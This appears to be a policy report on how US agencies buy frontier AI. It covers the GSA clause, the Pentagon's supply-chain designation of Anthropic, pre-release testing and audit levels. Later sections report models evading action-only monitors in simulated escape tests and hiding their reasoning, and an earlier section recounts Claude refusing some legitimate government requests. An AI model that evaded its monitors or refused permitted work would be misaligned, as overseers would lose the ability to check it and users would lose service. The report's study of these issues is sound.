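### What the clause leaves out

GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data. The government owns what its staff enter and what the model produces, and the contractor must delete both at the end of the contract. The clause does not require a pre-release evaluation, an outside audit of the developer or a minimum level of safety.

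The government's right to test applies to a system that an agency is already buying, and the developer may have released the model to the public by then. Agencies are also likely to test for problems that affect their own work. A benefits office has good reason to check whether its assistant invents eligibility rules, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Few agencies have the staff to run a weapons test. GSA has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department that may help, but the clause does not make a sale depend on it.

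Without an audit, the government also learns little about the developer as a company. A developer could meet every term for the model it sells while keeping a more capable, unreleased model on poorly secured servers. The contractor's checks on its subcontractors are unlikely to reveal this, since a small contractor can't make subcontractors accept an inspection.

### Would stricter terms drive vendors away?

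Vendors argue that heavier demands would leave the government with fewer products to choose from. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that the June draft might have "a chilling effect on contractor use and adoption of AI". The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, believes that parts of the final clause could still keep technology companies out of the public sector.

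This argument is strongest for small contractors, which can't change their suppliers' terms and may have few federal sales to spread the cost over. It also applied to the March ban on foreign components, because most software includes open-source code written by programmers around the world. If an agency lost vendors, its threat to refuse a product would also be less credible.

But some demands deter vendors much more than others. Many of the objections concerned data ownership, flow-down and political neutrality. Vendors also complained about undisclosed tests and notices of changes, but GSA kept the testing right and the seven-day notice in the final text. Eight days after the clause took effect, Wilkinson reported that Anthropic had expanded its agreement with GSA. At least one frontier developer therefore still wanted federal customers, though this is weak evidence about small contractors.

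The government could also direct its safety demands at the few companies that develop frontier models rather than the many contractors that build on them. A developer could have each major model tested once and give the results to every contractor, much as a cloud vendor can reuse one FedRAMP assessment across many agencies. In March, GSA was already willing to accept "system cards", in which developers describe a model's tests and limitations, as part of a vendor's documentation. A developer that already publishes system cards would lose little if GSA required the test results before a sale. An outside audit would be a much bigger demand, because the developer would have to let outsiders examine its records and systems.

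## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June 2026 the General Services Administration dropped its demand that vendors license their AI for any lawful government purpose. The US Department of Defense had made nearly the same demand of its own suppliers and kept it. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused, the department declared the company a supply chain risk. The health systems and aid agencies in earlier sections used their buying power to get better evidence, safer products or lower prices, whereas the department used its power to remove restrictions that the vendor had imposed for safety.

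### From contract to ban

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the events that followed.

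Anthropic's terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. Both were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce either prohibition.

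In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

At a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he said, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

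On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and other heavy users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began cutting off Claude within days.

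Anthropic received the formal designation letters on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### The department's case

The department holds that a supplier must not be able to limit or interrupt a military operation. Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president but not a software company's management. A supplier that can also forbid lawful uses gains a share of military authority without being elected.

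It can also be unclear in practice what counts as lethal autonomous warfare. A missile defence system, for example, might have ten seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Lawyers could argue about whether such a system qualifies, and a commander would not want to depend on the supplier's answer. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but the department thought this would give the company a veto.

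The department also pointed to two incidents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether the software would keep working.

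Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a model's maker can cause such problems without intending any harm. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

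### Anthropic's case

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that, based on the company's training and testing, Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. An analyst can check Claude's answer before anyone acts on it, but a fully autonomous weapon would act without that check.

Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law offers too little protection against surveillance, because existing law predates the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about each person but have only enough staff to piece them together for a few suspects, while a language model could do it for millions of people. Reuters (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* that Anthropic also opposes domestic mass surveillance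 as a violation of fundamental rights.

Anthropic denied that it wanted to run military operations. Amodei said that military decisions belonged to the department and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave the court evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and the government did not rebut this. To change how a model behaves, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department tests before using.

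The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Anthropic never disputed. It is a much weaker reason to ban Claude from civilian agencies or to forbid defence contractors from using it in unrelated commercial work. The department did have one reason to do more than end its own contract, since other contractors sold it products that contained Claude. But it could have prohibited Claude in those contracts without declaring Anthropic a danger to national security.

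### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth issued designations under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court read it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
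| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the 2010 law was aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at openly refusing a contract term. The department also skipped steps that the law and its own rules required. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered. Its risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

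Michael's assessment had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the summer the government had stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic. The district court concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law and blocked the president's ban. She also struck down Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. She did not require the department to keep buying Claude.

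The appeals court reached a different result under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, writing that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not find it decisive that Anthropic can't switch Claude off, because the company shapes each new version through training and the military can't keep using an old version forever. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

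The majority accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic later received the department's evidence and responded to it but did not change Hegseth's mind. It also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

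Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Henderson's worry seems justified. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could count as manipulating its product under the majority's reading. The secretary must still find a risk to national security, but judges rarely second-guess such findings, especially in wartime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the same judges had declined to suspend the designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in an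 active military conflict.

The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They differ more sharply about motive. The evidence for retaliation is strong. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement, and Michael's assessment cited the company's hostility in the press. But Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years without losing its contracts, and the department acted only after the company refused the new term. Both motives may have played a part. The contract dispute explains why the department wanted to stop using Claude, but not why it banned contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

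On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

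As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, noting that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force while the court considers the request for a rehearing.

### Rival developers and other agencies

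The department could do without Anthropic partly because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told the company in February that many vendors had never raised its concerns. Hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

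A safety layer could still help somewhat, for example by blocking certain outputs. But Hegseth's January instruction applies to every AI supplier, so a rival that follows it can't keep a contractual right to forbid a lawful use. The department may therefore accept a technical safeguard while rejecting the kind of restriction Anthropic wanted. Employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

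The administration has also made this kind of pressure more general by directing agencies, in a national security memorandum, to end contracts with companies whose conduct conflicts with its AI policies. A vendor could therefore lose business over its conduct even if its product works well.

### What the ban cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other department-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The department's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the company expected to lose at least 20 times the agreement's average annual value.

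Most of the threatened loss would therefore have come from other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

The forecast assumed that all the measures would take effect, including Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, so the actual loss was probably smaller, although Reuters reports that Anthropic still puts it in the billions. In response, the government cited press reports from April and June about the company's growing revenue. Lin gave these little weight because her order was protecting Anthropic at the time.

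However, her order did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, which stayed in force throughout. The growth therefore suggests that Anthropic can survive exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Revenue might still have grown faster without the exclusion, and the company might not have survived the full ban as easily.

The September ruling may drive away more customers. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for payroll might drop it to be safe. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, warns of greater uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026). Civilian agencies can still buy Claude through the General Services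 Administration.

### Leverage and purpose

The department threatened Anthropic with far more than the loss of a sale, but the company still refused to give up its restrictions. The cost of complying, as used in the first inequality in the opening section, was very high. Anthropic said that doing so would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. It also had enough other customers to survive, unlike a company that sold only to the military.

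The government's conduct made its threat less convincing. Within a few days it proposed compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, banned Claude as a security risk, and kept negotiating to buy it. In April, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, officials from several agencies discussed working with the company. News reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, had begun deploying the model. As with the drug negotiations in China, the buyer found the most capable product hardest to do without.

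A buyer that wanted safer AI could have used the same power to look into the weaknesses Anthropic reported. In January Amodei sent the department a detailed explanation of the two restrictions, based on how Anthropic's models behave and fail. The department could have asked for the test results, or hired someone to check whether Claude was as unreliable as Anthropic said. Instead, Michael counted the company's public statements against it in his assessment. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less about their models' weaknesses. In a brief to the San Francisco court, 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

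A public buyer's demands can also change with its leadership. The military had used Claude under Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years before Hegseth insisted on removing them. A later secretary could accept those restrictions again, or require stricter ones from every AI supplier, without new legislation.

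## Making frontier model testing a condition of sale

Neither court in the Anthropic case required the US government to buy a model on terms it disliked. The government could use the same freedom to refuse models that nobody outside the developer has tested. Developers already give it access to many models before release, but they do so voluntarily, and the General Services Administration (GSA) clause does not make a sale depend on test results.

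### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

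Developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what the model could do for a criminal who got past those safeguards. Ordinary customers can't run this test because they receive only the finished product. CAISI has said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later fixed (carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*).

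In March 2026 CAISI also agreed to help GSA evaluate models on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans to measure performance, security and functionality in agencies' everyday work. A benefits office could use such tests to check whether an assistant drafts accurate letters. But the agreement, as NIST describes it, does not stop an agency from buying a model that CAISI has never tested.

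The president's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second channel, run by national security agencies. These agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and later to the public. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons or a model's tendency to deceive its users.

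The new channel may have made CAISI's existing testing less public. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, although testing continued.

Developers have also begun to give private assessors inside access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not block the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). These assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both developers chose their assessors and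 negotiated the terms, so a government that relies on the reports has no say in what the assessors examine.

### The August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework for early access. A White House official said they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not say what was in the framework. The next day officials went over it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

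Campaigners and litigants have tried to get the framework published. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September, and a coalition from the left and right called for publication. The framework was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

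Events over the summer suggest that "voluntary" may not describe the framework well. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which made them unavailable to the public. It also reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners two weeks later at the government's request, then released it widely in July after the administration agreed. Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July, according to Forlini (2026).

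The administration would probably need a new law to make this kind of approval compulsory. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. A purchasing condition avoids much of this problem, because a developer that rejects it can still release its model and sell it to everyone else. For the same reason, it protects the public less than a permit would.

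### Three routes to a purchase condition

Tillipman describes three ways to turn voluntary testing into a condition of selling to the government.

Congress could pass a statute requiring agencies to buy only tested models, just as it required them to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. This would be the slowest route but the hardest for a later president to reverse, and Congress would have to debate the standard in public.

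The president could instead use executive procurement policy, in which an order leads to a budget office memorandum and agencies then change their purchasing rules. The Energy Department has already done this for the "unbiased AI principles". Its acquisition letter makes compliance "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and its clause binds subcontractors at every tier. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement about a material term risks a claim under the False Claims Act. An agency could write a similar letter about frontier testing.

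Even without a general policy, an agency could act through individual contracts. Its staff could favour vendors that took part in the government's testing, or treat participation as a sign that a vendor is reliable. A main contractor could also require the developer whose model it uses to take part. This route is the quickest, but outsiders would have to piece together the government's policy from thousands of separate documents.

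Tillipman expects some of this to happen without a deliberate decision. No agency wants to choose a model that later causes a disaster, so a vendor that can point to a government evaluation will look like a safer choice, even if the solicitation never mentions one. The cloud security programme FedRAMP likewise became a requirement in practice before Congress wrote it into law.

### Minimum requirement or extra points?

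An agency can require testing from every vendor or only award extra points for it. The choice matters most when one product is much better than its rivals.

Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for pre-release testing. Vendor A has not had its model tested and earns 80 points for everything else. Vendor B's tested model earns 74, plus the 10 for testing, so B wins by 84 to 80. If A earned 86, it would win without any test. If the agency made testing a minimum requirement, A would lose in both cases.

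Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first than a minimum requirement. That is plausible when vendors are closely matched, but less so when one has a clear lead, and the leader's model may also have the most dangerous abilities. A minimum requirement constrains that vendor only if the agency is willing to go without its product rather than grant a waiver.

### Tillipman's objection to a classified standard

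Tillipman does not want the NSA's designation to become the test that vendors have to meet. The NSA designates a model as a covered frontier model because the model is capable enough to be dangerous. An agency could easily misread the designation as proof of quality, or as a reason to avoid every model that has it.

A vendor would also struggle to challenge the result. It could contest the published terms of a solicitation, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them. The order gives developers no right to see their assessments, which agencies share only "as appropriate", and creates no right to sue.

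She accepts that the test questions should stay secret. As an alternative, she proposes that CAISI publish the methods and what the results mean, that accredited outside assessors run tests, and that the NSA supply threat information in a confidential annex. This seems a better basis for a purchase condition because a vendor can prepare for a published standard without knowing the exact questions.

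Another weakness is that the NSA both helps to write the benchmark and decides which models meet it. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests and leave the final decision to the NSA. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on developers for funding. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, to cover perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. CAISI's whole budget is $15 million, according to Third Way, a think tank that wants mandatory vetting.

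The NSA is also part of the defence department, which is still defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Even if the NSA's testers are fair, Anthropic has reason to doubt them, and so would any vendor in a dispute with the department.

Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. If agencies gave extra points for taking part, they would partly be rewarding companies for having been invited.

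### A review before federal contracts

Before the order existed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had proposed a more direct condition. In a letter to the president on 11 May, it recommended "conditioning federal contracts on having completed the established pre-deployment evaluation" and on the developer "receiving a greenlight for release". CAISI and its parent agency would develop the methods.

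The review would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The group wanted tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, as well as cyberattacks. It also proposed that reviewers step aside when their part of government is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. If officials read that rule broadly, it could exclude NSA staff from reviewing Anthropic's models today.

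The letter combines a completed evaluation, which gives the buyer information, with a "greenlight", which requires an official to decide that a model is safe enough to release. The greenlight is close to a licence for any developer that wants federal customers. Neither CAISI's agreements nor the NSA's designation involves such a decision, and the letter sets no pass mark. An agency could start with the easier condition, the evaluation, and announce in advance which results would lead it to demand more safeguards or refuse the model.

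Testing capacity limits either version. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a proposal for compulsory CAISI testing, under which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. A shortage of CAISI staff would therefore weaken the requirement. If testing ran late, a purchase condition could instead let the developer release its model to the public and stay eligible for contracts, but bar agencies from using the model until the results arrived.

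### Six contract terms

The opening section described three instruments: evidence before purchase, conditions on price, and duties after the sale. A public buyer could turn them into six terms for buying a frontier model.

| Term | What the developer would agree to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence file before award | Supply test results for the exact version on sale, including bad ones, and for a version without safeguards | The developer runs many of the tests itself |
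| Staged payment | Receive part of the price only after an agreed audit report arrives | A small sum won't influence a large developer |
| Audit access | Let an independent auditor see records and interview staff, and let the buyer read the full report | Qualified auditors are scarce |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents and near misses within days, including those at other customers | The developer may miss an incident or play it down |
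| Notice of changes | Announce material updates in advance and repeat the affected tests | Experts disagree about what is material |
| Right to suspend | Let the buyer stop using the model at once and return to an earlier version | The buyer's staff may depend on the model |

The payment an agency withholds until the developer delivers an audit needs to exceed what the audit costs the developer. Suppose an agency pays $20 million a year and wants an audit that would cost the developer $1 million. If the agency withholds 15 percent, or $3 million, the developer is $2 million better off delivering the audit. If it withholds only $500,000, the developer saves money by skipping the audit and giving up the payment.

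The agency should release the held-back money once the report arrives, whatever the auditor concludes. Otherwise the developer would have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. If the report is bad, the agency can use its right to suspend. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an auditor may soften its findings if it hopes for more work from the company it audits. An agency could avoid this by hiring the auditor itself and deducting the fee from the price. Several agencies could then share the report, much as aid agencies share WHO's assessments of medicines.

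Brundage and colleagues suggest that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. A contract could use this rule to decide when the developer has to test again. GSA's clause instead relies on the contractor to identify a harmful change. Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new audit, so the buyer would have to choose a measure. It might require new tests after any update that lowers the model's refusal rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests by more than five percentage points.

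### What each level of audit would reveal

"Independent audit" could mean a few weeks of testing or years of inspection, so a contract has to specify which. Brundage and colleagues define four levels and give rough costs, which they describe as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the company hides |
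| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Careless safety work, and results the company picked because they looked good | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and secret training |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

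Suppose a developer tests five versions of its safeguards, sees four fail and reports only the one that passed. A level 1 auditor would run its own tests but otherwise largely trust the developer's account. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and read its internal records, so it would have a good chance of finding the four failures. If the developer had also secretly trained a more dangerous model, an auditor would probably need the full computing records available at level 3 to find it.

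Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest, if significant investment began soon. The METR staff at Anthropic probably have more access than level 1 requires. But an audit also requires the auditor to decide what to examine and to check a defined set of claims.

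A public buyer could reasonably ask for level 1 in ordinary office contracts and level 2 where a failure could do serious harm, such as in defence or health care. The level 2 fee would be only half a percent of a $200 million contract. The shortage of auditors and the developer's worries about protecting its secrets are likely to be bigger obstacles than the cost.

### How much the evidence can prove

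A dangerous-capability test can show that a model is able to do something harmful, but it can't easily show that a model is unable to. Suppose testers ask a model 300 times to break into a well-defended computer system, and it fails every time. A model that succeeded once in 100 attempts would still fail all 300 about 5 percent of the time:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

The testers therefore can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 1 percent. An attacker who automated 1,000 attempts against similar systems might succeed about ten times. Attackers may also have better tools than the testers, or spend months drawing out abilities that a three-week test would miss.

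Monitoring after the sale has its own limits. Many systems for overseeing AI depend partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told them to escape from weak simulated environments, they also got past a monitor with access only to their actions more often than earlier models did. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace readable reasoning yet.

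A monitoring system that works when an agency signs a two-year contract may work less well with the models the vendor supplies in the second year. The agency should require tests of the monitor as well as of the model. For example, an auditor could tell the model to attempt forbidden actions in a safe environment and count how often the monitor catches them.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much access can matter. Anthropic had concluded that its models' misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards, and did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and these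 made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

A buyer with only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, which is a good argument for audit access as well as an evidence file. METR's reasoning also means that its reassurance will weaken as models improve, so a buyer should not apply the conclusion to the next model. METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

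Testing is still useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability gives the buyer a clear reason to act, and a negative result from skilled testers suggests that some dangers are less likely. A contract can accurately state which abilities the testers looked for, how hard they tried and what they found, but it should not describe a tested model as "safe".

### Risks outside the product

An ordinary contract covers the product the government buys. It can deal fairly well with wrong answers to citizens, leaks of an agency's data, and updates that weaken safeguards. It may also protect other customers who use the same model, if the developer fixes a problem for everyone.

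But some risks arise before a model is sold. A developer may first use it for months to write code and run experiments, and during that time thieves could steal it or it could take harmful actions inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, cites evidence that models used internally can become dangerously capable before their public release. The group's May letter gives the example of unauthorised access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had not generally released.

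Purchase conditions also tend to come too late to require a test before release. An agency could announce that it won't buy any model that skipped the test, but this would influence only developers that already hoped to sell the model to that agency. A government can suspend its own use of an open-weight model but can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

A buyer can attach conditions to the company as well as the product. The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules already cover contractors' own networks. An AI contract could similarly require the developer to store all its frontier models securely and report serious incidents involving unreleased ones. It could also let auditors examine how staff use AI internally. The blueprint explains why such examinations have to accompany model tests. Tests can show that a developer did nothing after a model crossed a danger threshold, but auditors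 may need to examine the company to learn that it never ran the tests.

One fairly modest term would hold the developer to its own published safety framework for the length of the contract. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but according to the blueprint, state laws require developers to publish such frameworks without guaranteeing that they are adequate. The blueprint also criticizes developers' freedom to revise their voluntary commitments at will. Under this term, the buyer would have grounds to withhold payment if the developer weakened its framework.

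Even so, a buyer that discovers a dangerous training run can stop paying or stop using the product, but it cannot stop the training. Under the blueprint, senior officials could order a developer to halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Congress would have to pass a law to create that power.

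## How much leverage public buyers have over frontier developers

Without a law like that, the US government depends largely on what developers will accept in a contract. A developer will accept more if the contract is worth more to it. Yet in the cases so far, some buyers with a very large share of a seller's business failed to hold it to their terms, and some with a small share succeeded.

| Buyer | Share of demand | Ability to refuse | Independent assessor | Sanction used | Result |
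|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS in England | Most of England's, little of the world's | Good until NICE recommends a drug | NICE | No duty to fund | Evidence rules held, price limit rose |
| Pharmac | Most of New Zealand's, little of the world's | Good, it can fund another drug | None outside Pharmac | Waiting list, lost tenders | Low prices, late drugs |
| German insurers | Most prescribed apps | Good, removal is the default | BfArM | Removal and refunds | 16 of 50 apps left the list |
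| Medicare | Most older Americans | Weak once hospitals use a product | A federal research agency reviews studies | No payment outside studies | Most requirements never ended |
| Aid agencies | High for vaccines and donor-funded drugs | Good if another listed product exists | WHO | Delisting, cancelled orders | Makers repeated their studies |
| Pentagon, cybersecurity | Very high for many suppliers | Weak, few are certified | Private firms, now suspended | Occasional lawsuits | Mostly self-assessment |
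| US cities, AI forms | Small | Varies | None | None | Vague answers |
| GSA, AI clause | About 1 percent for Anthropic | Good for one vendor, poor for all | None | None so far | Too early to tell |
| Pentagon, Anthropic | Under 1 percent | Good for one vendor | None | Ban and designation | Anthropic refused |

A buyer's share of a supplier's sales poorly predicts whether it can get the supplier to meet its standards. The Pentagon is almost the only customer of many weapons suppliers, yet it suspended its audits. Ranbaxy repeated its drug studies even though it sold little to the Global Fund's grant recipients.

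Buyers' terms held best when the default was to refuse the seller. A German app is removed from the list if its maker misses the deadline, and the Global Fund cancelled Meril's orders within weeks of WHO's notice. By contrast, at Medicare and the Pentagon, an official had to make an unpopular decision before a seller lost anything. The more successful buyers usually also had an expert body to check the evidence and alternatives to offer patients. Nine cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, especially since they tend to occur together.

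US agencies can choose among several frontier developers, which gives them leverage. But no rule blocks a sale when safety evidence is missing, and no outside assessor decides whether a purchase goes ahead.

### What governments pay the developers

Anthropic has disclosed the most because it has filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, reports from the filing that revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic's head of public sector told a court in March that the company expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026. Existing and expected Defense Department contracts accounted for more than $150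 million a year.

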